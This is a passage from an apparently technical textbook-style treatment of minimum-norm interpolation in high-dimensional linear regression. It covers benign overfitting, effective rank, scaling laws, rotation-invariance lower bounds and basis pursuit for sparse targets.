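The training error is zero for every n up to d, so it can't be used to detect the peak. Comparing n with d isn't always enough either. Nakkiran and colleagues simulated 30 features, half with variance 10 and half with variance 1, and found one peak near n = 15 and another at n = 30. With some other patterns of unequal variances, fitting the noise exactly barely raises the test error.

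A practitioner can get an early warning from the inputs alone by computing the sum of 1/sⱼ². This sum times σ² is the Euclidean error due to noise, so if a few terms dominate the sum, it is a sign that a few weak directions are amplifying the noise. A more direct check is to fit ŵ to random subsets of increasing size and measure each fit's error on held-out examples. If that error rises with subset size, the learner is approaching a peak.

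When examples are too scarce to set many aside, leave-one-out cross-validation is an alternative. It predicts each label from a fit to the other n − 1 examples. Hastie and colleagues give a formula that produces all n prediction errors without refitting. The error for example i is

[(XXᵀ)⁻¹y]ᵢ / [(XXᵀ)⁻¹]ᵢᵢ,

the i-th entry of the vector divided by the i-th diagonal entry of the matrix. In the running example, with labels 3 and 0, the vector is (2,−1) and both diagonal entries are 2/3, so the errors are 3 and −1.5. We can check the second by fitting only the first example, which gives (1.5,0,1.5) and predicts 1.5 for a label of 0.

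For ridge regression, XXᵀ + λI replaces XXᵀ in the formula. The learner computes the average squared error for a range of penalties and chooses the one that gives the smallest error. Hastie and colleagues prove that for isotropic features and a prior that favours no direction, in the limit of large n and d, this choice does as well as the best penalty. Because the left-out labels are noisy, the average squared error estimates the prediction error plus σ². Since σ² is the same for every λ, it doesn't affect the choice.

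The learner can instead estimate σ² and ‖w*‖² and compute λ = dσ²/‖w*‖² directly. Estimating the noise seems impossible at first, since an exact fit leaves no residuals. But two simple statistics depend on signal and noise in different proportions. For isotropic Gaussian inputs of unit variance, ‖y‖² has mean n(‖w*‖² + σ²), while ‖Xᵀy‖² has mean n(n + d + 1)‖w*‖² + ndσ². Solving for the signal gives the estimate

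(‖Xᵀy‖² − d‖y‖²) / (n(n + 1)) for ‖w*‖²,

and subtracting it from the average squared label gives an estimate of σ². The estimate of ‖w*‖² can be inaccurate or even negative when n is much smaller than d.

Stark and Steinberger extend estimators of this kind, which Dicker introduced in 2014, to features that are not Gaussian. They prove that, under the prior that favours no direction, the resulting penalty approaches the best one as n and d grow in proportion. Choosing the penalty this way also takes less computation than cross-validation. Cross-validation is safer when the true weights may be aligned with high-variance features, because it measures prediction error directly, while the formula λ = dσ²/‖w*‖² relies on the prior.

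## Unequal feature variances, and accurate learning from far fewer than d samples

Accurate prediction takes nearly d examples if all features have the same variance, but can take far fewer if the variances differ. In one example below, a learner has 10,010 features and 100 noise-free examples, and the minimum-norm interpolant ŵ has about 1 percent of the zero predictor's error, compared with 99 percent if the variances were equal. The error is lower because ten features have a thousand times the variance of the others, whose true weights are all zero.

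In this section, "error" means prediction error unless stated otherwise. The features are uncorrelated, with variances μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … ≥ μ_d. We can reduce correlated features to this case by rotating the axes to align with the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix Σ. Rotation preserves length, so it doesn't change which interpolant is shortest.

### The general error formula

As before, ŵ misses the true weights by (I − P)w* and adds the noise term X⁺ε. For given inputs, weighting each direction by its variance and averaging over the noise leaves

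expected error = w*ᵀ(I − P)Σ(I − P)w* + σ² tr((XᵀX)⁺Σ).

Hastie and colleagues call the two terms the bias and the variance. The first is the signal error, which noise-free labels would also leave. The second is the noise error. With the singular vectors vⱼ and singular values sⱼ of X, the noise error equals

σ²(v₁ᵀΣv₁/s₁² + … + vₙᵀΣvₙ/sₙ²).

The numerator vⱼᵀΣvⱼ is the variance of fresh inputs along vⱼ. It is always 1 for isotropic features, so every small singular value makes predictions worse. When the variances are unequal, fresh inputs may hardly vary along a direction with a small singular value, in which case a large error in the weights along that direction has little effect on predictions.

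### Weak features act as a ridge penalty

Suppose ten strong features have variance 1 and 10,000 weak features have variance 0.001. All are independent Gaussians, n is 100, and the true weights have length 1 and lie entirely on the strong features. Let A be the part of the data matrix that holds the strong features and B the part that holds the weak ones. The formula for ŵ gives its strong weights as

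Aᵀ(AAᵀ + BBᵀ)⁻¹y.

Each diagonal entry of BBᵀ is the squared length of one example's weak part, which averages 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 with a standard deviation of only 0.14. Each off-diagonal entry is the dot product of two examples' weak parts, which averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. So BBᵀ is close to 10 times the identity matrix, with eigenvalues between about 8 and 12. Replacing it by 10I gives

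Aᵀ(AAᵀ + 10I)⁻¹y,

which is ridge regression on the ten strong features with a penalty of 10. The learner set no penalty, but the weak features supply one equal to the sum of their variances.

The squared singular values of A are about 100, the number of examples times the variance. The implicit penalty therefore shrinks the strong weights by about 9 percent, to 100/110 of their size. Because the error is quadratic, this shrinkage adds only about 1 percent of the zero predictor's error.

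The weak features also absorb most of the label noise. To fit an error εᵢ in one label, the learner can add εᵢ/10 times the weak part of xᵢ to the weights. This changes the prediction for xᵢ by εᵢ, because that weak part has squared length 10. It changes the prediction for a fresh input by only about 1 percent of εᵢ, because the weak parts of two different inputs are nearly orthogonal. The 100 memorised errors have random signs, so they add a variance of about 100 × (0.01σ)² = 0.01σ². Noise in the ten strong weights adds roughly another 0.09σ², for a total noise error of about 0.1σ².

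For comparison, ordinary least squares on the ten strong features alone would have an error of 10σ²/89, or about 0.11σ². A learner who uses ŵ does about as well without being told which features matter.

ŵ predicts well but is far from w*. The memorised noise gives the weak weights a squared length of about 9σ². With σ² = 0.25, its Euclidean error is therefore more than twice that of the zero predictor, although its prediction error is only 0.035.

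### A formula for any set of variances

Hastie and colleagues give a formula for the expected error with any variances and any true weights. The version here follows Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, whose notation is simpler. First find the positive number κ that solves

μ₁/(μ₁ + κ) + … + μ_d/(μ_d + κ) = n.

This is a fixed-point equation, which usually has to be solved numerically. The j-th term, Lⱼ = μⱼ/(μⱼ + κ), is approximately the average fraction of the j-th true weight that ŵ recovers. Let D be the sum of the squares Lⱼ². Then

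signal error ≈ n/(n − D) × the sum of (1 − Lⱼ)²μⱼ(w*ⱼ)²,

noise error ≈ σ²D/(n − D).

The recovered fractions always add up to n. With equal variances, each is n/d, and the formula again gives a relative error of 1 − n/d. With unequal variances, ŵ recovers most of the weight in directions with variance well above κ and little in those with variance well below it. In the example, κ is about 0.109, so ŵ recovers 90 percent of each strong weight and 0.9 percent of each weak one. The fractions for the strong features add up to about 9 of the total of 100, and those for the 10,000 weak features make up the remaining 91.

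The table applies the formula to the same features at different sample sizes, with σ² = 0.25. The zero predictor has error 1 throughout.

| Examples | Signal error | Noise error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.207 | 0.052 | 0.259 |
| 100 | 0.011 | 0.025 | 0.035 |
| 300 | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.017 |
| 1,000 | 0.000 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 5,000 | 0.000 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 9,000 | 0.000 | 2.228 | 2.228 |

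Twenty examples remove three quarters of the zero predictor's error. The total error is lowest near 300 examples and then rises, because more memorised errors are spread over the same 10,000 weak features. When n is much larger than 10 and much smaller than 10,000, the noise error is roughly σ²(10/n + n/10,000), which is smallest at n = √(10 × 10,000), or about 316. The error still peaks near n = d, as it does with isotropic features, but a few hundred examples is far below that.

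The total number of features therefore matters much less than how their variance is distributed. Good predictions require n to be well above the number of strong features and well below the number of weak ones. In addition, n times the variance of each strong feature must be well above the sum of the weak variances, or the implicit penalty shrinks the strong weights too much.

Hastie and colleagues prove that the formula approximates the error on a typical data set, not only the error averaged over data sets. They assume that the features are independent after suitable rotation and rescaling, that the variances have fixed upper and lower bounds, and that d/n stays bounded and away from 1. Their bound on the approximation error shrinks as n^(−1/7), though they expect the true rate to be n^(−1/2). Mallinar and colleagues take the formula from statistical physics derivations that are not fully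 rigorous, but report that it usually matches experiments closely even at modest n.

### When the best ridge penalty is zero

If weak features already act as a penalty, adding another penalty can make predictions worse. Hastie and colleagues show this in a latent-space model, where the label depends on m hidden variables and each observed feature is a noisy measurement of a combination of them. The hidden variables and the measurement noise are independent, with variance 1. In the simplest version, Σ has m strong directions of variance 1 + d/m and d − m weak directions of variance 1, and the true weights lie along the strong directions.

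Adding features raises the implicit penalty to about d, but it raises the strong variances in proportion. When d is much larger than m, the fraction of each strong weight that ŵ misses therefore settles near

d/(nd/m + d) = m/(n + m).

This equals the error of ridge regression on the hidden variables themselves with a penalty of m. From the isotropic case, the best penalty for m such variables is m/S, where S is the signal-to-noise ratio. The implicit penalty already exceeds this value when S is above 1, so any further penalty increases the error, but a positive penalty still helps when S is below 1.

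One of their calculations uses 20 examples per hidden variable and label noise with standard deviation 0.1, so S is 100. With 400 examples, the implicit penalty would be about 20 and the best penalty about 0.2. As this suggests, they find that the best explicit penalty tends to zero when d is much larger than n, even though the labels are noisy. They also find that the error of ŵ keeps falling as d grows beyond n. Each new feature is another measurement of the same hidden variables, so the measurement noise averages out.

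Hastie and colleagues trace the idea that noise in the features acts like a ridge penalty to Webb (1994) and Bishop (1995). They also show that the alignment of the target is essential. If the true weights are spread evenly over all directions, ridge regression with some positive penalty always predicts better than ŵ in the limit of large n and d.

The best ridge penalty can be negative, because a negative penalty cancels part of the implicit one. For the 10,010 features with n = 100 and σ² = 0.25, extending the formula to ridge regression gives a best penalty of about −2, which lowers the error only slightly, from 0.035 to 0.034.

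Correlation between features can also create strong directions. Mahdaviyeh and Naulet (2019), in *Risk of the Least Squares Minimum Norm Estimator*, give the example of d features with variance 1 in which every pair has the same correlation a. The direction that weights all features equally has variance 1 + (d − 1)a, while every direction perpendicular to it has variance 1 − a. With 10,000 features, a correlation of 0.5 and 100 examples, ŵ misses about 1 percent of the weight along the strong direction.

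Mahdaviyeh and Naulet study a fixed number of strong directions when d grows faster than n. They prove that the error of ŵ becomes negligible compared with that of the zero predictor if the strong variances grow faster than d/n, within limits on their size and on the noise. Only some fixed fraction of the true weights' squared length needs to lie along the strong directions, because the growing variances make that part dominate the labels.

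### Effective rank and the cut-off index

Real data rarely divide so neatly into strong and weak features. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, show where to draw the line for any list of variances. They set aside the k largest variances and describe the rest by two effective ranks:

r_k = (μ_{k+1} + μ_{k+2} + …)/μ_{k+1},

R_k = (μ_{k+1} + μ_{k+2} + …)²/(μ²_{k+1} + μ²_{k+2} + …).

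Both ranks equal the number of remaining directions when the remaining variances are all equal, and are much smaller when a few variances dominate. In general, R_k lies between r_k and r_k².

The cut-off index k* is the smallest k for which r_k ≥ bn, where b is a constant above 1. This means the remaining variances sum to at least bn times the largest of them. No single weak direction then dominates BBᵀ, so all its eigenvalues are of the same order and the weak directions act like a ridge penalty.

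The theorem assumes that the features are independent after rotation and rescaling, with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's up to a constant. The constants b, c and c₁ depend only on those tails. If k* is at least n/c₁, the expected error is at least σ²/c, so fitting the noise exactly always has a substantial cost. Otherwise, the expected error is at least

(σ²/c)(k*/n + n/R_{k*}).

For Gaussian noise, the error is also at most

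c‖w*‖²μ₁ max(√(r₀/n), r₀/n, √(log(1/δ)/n)) + c log(1/δ)σ²(k*/n + n/R_{k*}),

with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that log(1/δ) < n/c.

The noise terms match those in the example. Each of the k* strong directions adds about σ²/n to the error, as in ordinary regression. A weak direction of variance μⱼ adds about σ²nμⱼ²/T², where T is the sum of the weak variances, and summing over the weak directions gives σ²n/R_{k*}.

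With ten strong features of variance 1 and 10,000 weak ones of variance 0.001, r₀ is 20 and r₉ is 11, both below n = 100. But r₁₀ is 10/0.001 = 10,000, so k* is 10 for any b up to 100. R₁₀ is also 10,000. Ignoring the constants, the noise error is

σ²(10/100 + 100/10,000) = 0.11σ²,

close to the 0.098σ² from the fixed-point formula. Since the theorem leaves its constants unspecified, it cannot give this number itself, only how the error scales.

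The bound on the signal error is much looser. Even before multiplying by c, its first term is √(20/100), or about 0.45, while the actual signal error is about 0.011. Mahdaviyeh and Naulet explain that Bartlett and colleagues bound this error using the largest difference between the sample covariance and Σ in any direction, without taking into account the direction of the true weights.

Tsigler and Bartlett (2023) later removed this weakness, in work that *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) extends to classification. Up to constants, and under similar conditions, their signal error is

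(T/n)² × (the sum of (w*ⱼ)²/μⱼ over j ≤ k*) + (the sum of μⱼ(w*ⱼ)² over j > k*).

The first part comes from the implicit penalty T, which shrinks each strong weight by a fraction of about T/(nμⱼ). Squaring that fraction and multiplying by μⱼ(w*ⱼ)² gives the expression. The second part is the weak features' contribution to the true output, which ŵ mostly fails to capture. In the example, T is 10 and the second part is zero, so the estimate is (10/100)² = 0.01, very close to the actual value.

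The result also covers ridge regression, which adds the explicit penalty λ to T. A larger T reduces the effect of noise but shrinks the strong weights more.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Bartlett and colleagues call overfitting benign when an exact fit to noisy labels still predicts almost as well as w* itself. Mallinar and colleagues turn this into three categories according to what happens to the expected error as n grows. Overfitting is benign if the error tends to zero, tempered if it tends to a positive finite limit, and catastrophic if it grows without limit. (They include the noise in fresh labels, which adds σ² to each of these limits.)

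The categories are most informative when there are infinitely many features with fixed variances, so that n stays below d however much data the learner collects. Using the fixed-point formula, Mallinar and colleagues find an example of each:

| Variance of feature j | Limit of the error | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(j logᵃ j), with a > 1 | 0 | Benign |
| j^(−a), with a > 1 | (a − 1)σ² | Tempered |
| j^(−log j) | Infinite | Catastrophic |

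To derive the tempered limit, we approximate the sums in the formula for large n by integrals over j, with Lⱼ = 1/(1 + κjᵃ). Integrating Lⱼ by parts gives a times the integral of Lⱼ − Lⱼ², so n = a(n − D). Then D = n(1 − 1/a), and the noise error σ²D/(n − D) equals (a − 1)σ². Simulations by Mallinar and colleagues at n = 1,024 agree with this limit.

The effective rank r_k explains the differences. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) proves that overfitting is benign, tempered or catastrophic depending on whether k/r_k tends to zero, a positive number or infinity as k grows. For the power law j^(−a), the limit is a − 1, which is also the coefficient of σ² in the error. If each variance is half the one before, r_k is 2 for every k, so k/r_k grows without limit. Overfitting is then catastrophic because there are too few weak directions of similar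 variance to spread the noise across.

With fixed variances, overfitting is benign only if they fall barely fast enough for their sum to be finite. Even then, the noise error shrinks slowly, roughly like 1/log n. Bartlett and colleagues therefore regard this case as unusual and give a more robust one, in which d is finite but grows faster than n. The variances can then fall exponentially, provided the same small amount is added to each. Overfitting is benign if the sum of these added amounts is much less than n, but not exponentially small compared with n. The ten strong and 10,000 weak features are a simple version of this case.

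Kernel regression without a penalty also has fixed variances, and is a minimum-norm fit in a space with possibly infinitely many features. For inputs of dimension q, the Laplace kernel's variances fall like j^(−(q+1)/q), so its noise error tends to σ²/q, or a tenth of the noise variance for q = 10. The Gaussian kernel's variances fall much faster, and its overfitting is catastrophic. A fixed positive ridge penalty makes all these cases benign, as long as the kernel can represent the target.

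Mallinar and colleagues also trained image classifiers on data with some labels flipped at random. When the networks fitted every label, the test error levelled off above zero as n grew, which is tempered behaviour. Stopping training early brought the error close to zero. The linear theory proves nothing about these networks, because they are nonlinear, but the pattern is the same. For interpolants of other norms, *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that the outcome can also depend on whether the features are Gaussian.

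### How fast the error falls under a power law

With power-law variances, we can also calculate how quickly a learner improves with more data. Suppose feature j has variance j^(−a) and contributes j^(−b) to the variance of the noise-free labels, with a and b both above 1. A larger b means the target depends more on the high-variance features. The assumption about b is a form of source condition.

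The fixed-point equation makes κ proportional to n^(−a), which is the variance of the n-th feature. The interpolant therefore learns roughly the first n directions and misses most of the rest. With noise-free labels, the missed contributions add up to about n^(1−b), and shrinkage of the strong weights adds a term of order n^(−2a). The error therefore falls like

n^(−min(b − 1, 2a)),

apart from a logarithmic factor when b − 1 = 2a. For a = b = 2, all the true weights have the same size, but the strong features still dominate the labels. The formula then gives ŵ a relative error of about 1.5/n, so 100 examples leave 1.5 percent of the zero predictor's error, even with millions of features.

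With noisy labels, the error of ŵ can't fall below (a − 1)σ², so the learner needs a penalty to keep improving. A penalty that limits learning to about m directions costs roughly σ²m/n in noise and m^(1−b) in missed signal. The two balance at m = n^(1/b), where the error is of order

n^(−(b − 1)/b).

For a = b = 2, this rate is 1/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many examples, whereas without noise it takes twice as many. Ridge regression reaches this rate only when b is at most 2a + 1. For larger b, its shrinkage of the strong weights limits the rate to n^(−2a/(2a+1)). For a = 2 and b = 9, these are the two rates in the earlier comparison of ridge regression with gradient descent.

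Researchers use these calculations as simple models of neural scaling laws, the regular relations between a network's test error and the amount of data or the size of the model. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) notes that many such laws are known from experiments with deep networks, but rigorous proofs exist mainly for linear and kernel models. *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025) analyses kernel ridge regression and finds that a scaling law's exponent depends on how fast the variances fall and how smooth the target is, so different data sets should give different exponents.

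Model size can limit the error in a similar way to sample size. *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (2025) considers a learner that is given only M random combinations of the features. Even with unlimited data, its expected error stays at about M^(1−b). The noise-free interpolant's error scales as n^(1−b) when b − 1 is below 2a.

*Scaling Laws for Dynamic Mini-Batch SGD in Sketched Linear Regression* (2026) proves that the sample covariance follows the same power law as Σ, up to constant factors, for a number of directions proportional to the smaller of n and the model size. This supports the idea that n examples reveal about n directions. *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (2026) derives rates for a learner that combines data from a source task and a target task with the same true weights.

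A power law is a modelling choice. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) calls it the standard testbed for learning curves in high-dimensional regression. The paper conjectures that its findings also hold for other variances that fall gradually, but not for every set of unequal variances.

### When the target depends on weak features

All these gains disappear if the labels depend on the weak features. With the same 10,010 features and 100 noise-free examples, but all the true weights on the 10,000 weak features, the interpolant recovers only 0.9 percent of each weight. According to the formula, its error is 8 percent higher than the zero predictor's.

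The learner does worse than predicting zero because the weak features' contribution to the labels acts like noise when it fits the weights of the ten strong features. Fitting that contribution exactly moves the strong weights away from their correct value of zero, and these errors have a large effect on predictions for new inputs. The earlier guarantee that ŵ beats the zero predictor on noise-free labels applies only to Euclidean error. The zero predictor also lies in the data span, so the projection Pw* is not the best predictor in the span here.

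It takes about 300 examples to match the zero predictor and 5,000 to halve its error. As in the isotropic case, the required sample size is proportional to the number of features. The error for a mixed target falls in between. If the weak features produced a tenth of the label variance, the relative error at n = 100 would be about 12 percent, nearly all of it from that tenth.

This danger is realistic only if the true weights can be large. For the labels to have a variance of 1, w* must have a squared length of 1,000 if the target uses only the weak features, but only 1 if it uses only the strong ones. A learner with good reason to think w* is short can therefore expect the strong features to account for most of the variance in the labels, and can check this by measuring the error of ŵ on held-out examples.

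Analysts often rescale every feature to unit variance before fitting, which can also destroy a favourable structure. Here it would make all 10,010 features isotropic, and with 100 noise-free examples the relative error for the original target would rise from about 1 percent to 99 percent. But rescaling helps if the target depends on features with small variances.

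## Sparse targets, and learners that use the coordinate axes

A learner can also learn from far fewer than d examples if the target is sparse. With 1,000 isotropic features, ten of which matter, about 60 noise-free examples are usually enough to recover w* exactly. With that many examples, the minimum-norm interpolant ŵ still has 94 percent of the zero predictor's error. No algorithm that treats all directions alike can do better, and this includes many neural networks.

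In the simplest sparse problem, the label is a copy of one feature. If the features are Gaussian, a single example is enough to identify it, because only one of the d entries equals the label. If the features are independent and take the values 1 and −1 with equal probability, an irrelevant feature matches the label on all n examples with probability 2⁻ⁿ. With 1,000 features and 20 examples, the expected number of false matches is about 0.001. In both cases, the learner compares each feature with the label separately, so the method depends on the choice of coordinate axes.

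### Algorithms that ignore the axes

An algorithm is rotation invariant if its predictions stay the same when we rotate all the training inputs and the new input together. Writing f for the prediction, this means that for every rotation or reflection U,

f(Ux; Ux₁, …, Uxₙ, y) = f(x; x₁, …, xₙ, y).

If the algorithm uses random numbers, the two sides only need to have the same distribution.

The minimum-norm interpolant is rotation invariant. Its prediction is c₁(x · x₁) + … + cₙ(x · xₙ), where c = (XXᵀ)⁻¹y, so it depends on the inputs only through dot products, which rotation preserves. Ridge regression and gradient descent from zero are rotation invariant for the same reason. Rescaling each feature to unit variance before fitting breaks the invariance, because it treats the axes separately.

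Warmuth, Kotłowski and Amid (2020), in *A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network*, prove that the class also contains neural networks with a fully connected first layer. Each unit in that layer computes the dot product of the input with its own weight vector, and the later layers receive only these dot products. If we rotate the inputs and the initial weight vectors together, the dot products stay the same. On each example, the gradient for a unit's weight vector is the input times a number that depends on the inputs and first-layer weights only through the dot products, so every update rotates as well. After any number of steps, the weight vectors are rotated copies of those that training without the rotation would have produced, and the predictions are the same.

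In practice the initial weights are not rotated along with the data, but if they start at zero or as independent Gaussians, rotating them would not change their distribution, so the distribution of the predictions stays the same too. This holds for any number and type of later layers, but it depends on the training method. Optimisers such as Adam and Adagrad adjust the step size of each weight separately, so their results depend on the choice of axes.

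### A lower bound on orthogonal inputs

The lower bound of Warmuth and colleagues uses a Hadamard matrix, a square matrix of 1s and −1s whose rows are perpendicular. For d = 4, the rows can be

(1,1,1,1), (1,−1,1,−1), (1,1,−1,−1) and (1,−1,−1,1).

Let the target be the first feature, so that w* = (1,0,0,0). Every label is then 1, so a learner could succeed by always predicting 1. To prevent this, we multiply each row and its label by a random sign sᵢ. The label is still the first entry of the input, but it is now equally likely to be 1 or −1.

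The d inputs are perpendicular and all have length √d, so some rotation maps the i-th input to √d times the i-th coordinate vector. The rotated inputs are the same whatever the signs were. A rotation-invariant algorithm must predict as if it had received these rotated inputs, which contain no information about the signs. The n training labels reveal only their own signs. For each unseen example, then, a prediction a has expected squared error

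½(1 − a)² + ½(1 + a)² = 1 + a²,

which is at least 1. There are d − n unseen examples, and the loss on the others is at least zero, so

average loss over all d examples ≥ (d − n)/d = 1 − n/d.

The minimum-norm interpolant attains this bound, because every unseen input is perpendicular to the data span and ŵ therefore predicts zero for it. Even after training on d − 1 examples, no rotation-invariant algorithm beats the zero predictor on the unseen ones, although the correct answer is the first entry of every input.

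Without the random signs, a bound of 1 − n/(d − 1) still holds if the target is any other column of the Hadamard matrix and the rows arrive in random order. The condition on the initial weights is necessary, because a network whose first-layer weights all started at (1,0,0,0) would need no examples.

### Gaussian inputs

Perpendicular inputs are an extreme case, because the training examples say nothing about the others. For independent standard Gaussian features and true weights of length 1, Warmuth and colleagues prove that the average loss over d examples, n of them used for training, is at least

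(1 − n/d)².

Rotating Gaussian inputs doesn't change their distribution, so a rotation-invariant algorithm has the same expected error for every w* of length 1, sparse or not. The earlier bound for random targets therefore applies to each such w*, and the expected error on fresh inputs is at least 1 − n/d. Only a fraction 1 − n/d of the d examples are unseen, so the average loss over all d examples is at least (1 − n/d)², which ŵ again attains. With n = d/2, the average loss is at least 1/4 over all the examples and at least 1/2 over the unseen ones.

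This argument requires the input distribution to be the same in every direction. If the relevant feature has a much larger variance than the others, a rotation-invariant algorithm can find it, as ŵ did with the ten strong features.

### Earlier bounds, and why kernels do not help

*Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) draws the same contrast for classification. It proves a lower bound for rotation-invariant algorithms, and shows that the number of examples needed by logistic regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant features.

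For regression, Warmuth and Vishwanathan (2005) obtained the bound 1 − n/d by a different argument, which Warmuth and colleagues restate and extend. The argument holds even if the learner first transforms the inputs by any fixed feature map, as kernel methods do. Each of the d columns of the Hadamard matrix serves in turn as the target, with the same n training examples. Gradient descent from zero always gives a weight vector that is a weighted sum of the n transformed inputs, so the d × d matrix of predictions for all examples and targets has rank at most n. Because the Hadamard matrix has d equal singular values, the squared error of any rank-n approximation to it is at least a fraction (d − n)/d of the sum of its squared entries.

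This bound is an average over targets because a feature map could be designed to suit any one of them. A similar bound, 1 − cn/d for some constant c, holds for random inputs of 1s and −1s. For a fully connected linear network with two layers, the rank is at most 2n + 1 whatever the initial weights, so the bound becomes 1 − (2n + 1)/d. With three layers, the rank grows too quickly for the method to be useful.

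### Multiplicative updates and the sparsely connected network

A small change to the network removes the limitation. Warmuth and colleagues use a "spindly" network, which connects each feature to the output by its own chain of two edges instead of connecting every input to every unit. Each weight is then a product, wⱼ = uⱼvⱼ, as in the diagonal linear networks mentioned under fine-tuning.

Let gⱼ be the gradient of the loss with respect to wⱼ. A small gradient step of size α on uⱼ and vⱼ changes wⱼ by about −α(uⱼ² + vⱼ²)gⱼ, which equals −2αwⱼgⱼ when uⱼ = vⱼ. So for a given gradient, each weight changes in proportion to its current size. Suppose all weights start tiny, and the relevant one grows by 10 percent per step while the irrelevant ones grow by 1 percent. After 70 steps, the relevant weight is about 790 times its initial size, while the others have about doubled. The exponentiated gradient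 algorithm of Kivinen and Warmuth (1997) makes proportional updates directly by multiplying each weight by an exponential function of its gradient.

Amid and Warmuth (2020) proved that the spindly network reaches an expected squared loss of about log(d)/n when the target is a single noise-free feature and all features lie between 0 and 1. The learner makes one pass over the data, clips its predictions, and finally predicts with one of its n intermediate weight vectors, chosen at random. To compare on the same range, Warmuth and colleagues prove a lower bound of ¼(1 − n/(d − 1)) for rotation-invariant algorithms on Hadamard inputs shifted to 0 and 1. With d = 1,024 and n = 256, the bound is 0.19, while log(d)/n is about 0.03.

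If the network starts close enough to zero and trains until it fits the labels, it converges to the interpolant with the smallest sum of absolute weights. *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (Kur, Rugina and colleagues, 2026) reviews the work behind this result. If the network starts farther from zero, it converges to a solution between that interpolant and the one with the smallest Euclidean norm.

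### Minimum-ℓ1-norm interpolation

The sum of the absolute weights is the ℓ1 norm, written ‖w‖₁, and choosing the interpolant that minimises it is known as basis pursuit. In the running example, the interpolants are (3 + t, t, −t), with ℓ1 norm

|3 + t| + 2|t|.

Moving t away from zero can reduce the first term by at most |t| but adds 2|t| to the rest, so the minimum is at t = 0. Basis pursuit therefore returns the true weights (3,0,0), whose ℓ1 norm is 3. The minimum-norm interpolant (2,−1,1) has a smaller Euclidean norm but an ℓ1 norm of 4.

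The same comparison gives the general condition for exact recovery. Basis pursuit returns w*, and nothing else, if every nonzero null-space vector z satisfies

|the sum of sign(w*ⱼ)zⱼ over the relevant features| < the sum of |zⱼ| over the irrelevant features.

In the example, z is a multiple of (1,1,−1), so the condition is 1 < 2, which holds. If the true weights are (1,1,0), the condition becomes 2 < 1 and fails. The labels are then 1 and 1, and basis pursuit returns (0,0,1), which fits them and is sparser than the true weights, but is wrong. Its squared Euclidean error is 3, compared with 4/3 for ŵ and 2 for the zero predictor.

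Both results have a geometric interpretation, which Kur and Pathak use in their analysis. Take the columns of X and their negatives as points in the n-dimensional space of labels, and form the smallest convex shape that contains them. The ℓ1 norm of the basis pursuit solution is the factor by which we must scale this shape for its boundary to reach y. Here the columns are (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), and the shape is a hexagon. The labels (3,0) lie in the same direction from the origin as the corner (1,0), three times as far away, so the solution uses only the first feature. The labels (1,1) are the corner given by the third column, so the solution uses only the third feature.

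Searching directly for the sparsest interpolant would need even fewer examples. With noise-free Gaussian inputs, s + 1 examples identify a target with s nonzero weights. But the learner might have to test every set of s features, and there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 features from 1,000. Basis pursuit avoids this search because it is a linear programme, which fast methods can solve.

### How many examples an s-sparse target needs

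Basis pursuit recovers an s-sparse target exactly from a number of noise-free examples of order

s · log(d/s).

*On the robustness of minimum norm interpolators and regularized empirical risk minimizers* (Chinot, Löffler and van de Geer, 2020) obtains exact recovery at this scale as a special case of a bound for noisy labels. The paper assumes Gaussian inputs and a d that exceeds n by at least a logarithmic factor. The features may be correlated, provided that no weight vector concentrated on the relevant features gives an output with almost no variance. Otherwise, an irrelevant feature could be a near copy of a relevant one, and the two would be hard to distinguish.

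For isotropic Gaussian inputs the boundary is sharp. When d is much larger than n, but its logarithm is much smaller than n, Kur and colleagues place it at

s ≈ n / (2 log(d/n)),

a scale that they credit to Donoho and Tanner (2009). For s = 10 and d = 1,000, the formula gives 57 examples. For a million features it gives 173, so a thousand times as many features require only about three times as many examples. A rotation-invariant algorithm would need 900 examples in the first case and 900,000 in the second just to reach a relative error of 10 percent.

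For the house-sparrow data, with 1,918 birds and 182,848 markers, the formula allows about 210 nonzero marker effects. This figure is only illustrative, because the formula assumes uncorrelated Gaussian markers and noise-free body masses. Even so, a trait that depends on thousands of markers would be far beyond the boundary.

Changing the norm can take a learner from recovering the target exactly to failing completely, without changing its fit to the training data. Kur and colleagues construct a family of norms that split a weight vector into two parts and add the ℓ1 norm of one part to a multiple of the largest absolute entry of the other. For a suitable sparse target w*, the learner returns w* exactly when the multiple is above a critical value. Just below that value, it returns an interpolant that spreads its weight almost evenly over all features, and its relative error tends to 1. They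 propose this as a model of grokking, in which a neural network fits its training data long before its test error falls.

### The cost of fitting noise with few features

With noisy labels, basis pursuit pays for its preference for few features. Wang, Donhauser and Yang (2021), in *Tight bounds for minimum l1-norm interpolation of noisy data*, prove that for isotropic Gaussian inputs its error is

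σ²/log(d/n),

up to a correction that is small when d is much larger than n. The result requires d to be at least of order n(log n)² and at most exponential in n^(1/5). The number of nonzero true weights can be at most of order n/log(d/n)⁵, but within that limit the error does not depend on w*. It tends to zero as d/n grows, which disproved a conjecture by Chinot and colleagues.

The error declines very slowly as d/n grows. At n = 400 and d = 20,000, a case that Wang and colleagues also simulated, it is about 0.26σ². Halving it with the same 400 examples would require squaring d/n, from 50 to 2,500, which means using a million features.

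In the same case, the Euclidean interpolant adds only about 0.02σ² of noise error, because it spreads the memorised noise over all 20,000 features, while basis pursuit uses at most 400. But the Euclidean interpolant misses 98 percent of the target's squared length, so for a target with one nonzero weight, basis pursuit has the lower error when σ² is below roughly four times ‖w*‖².

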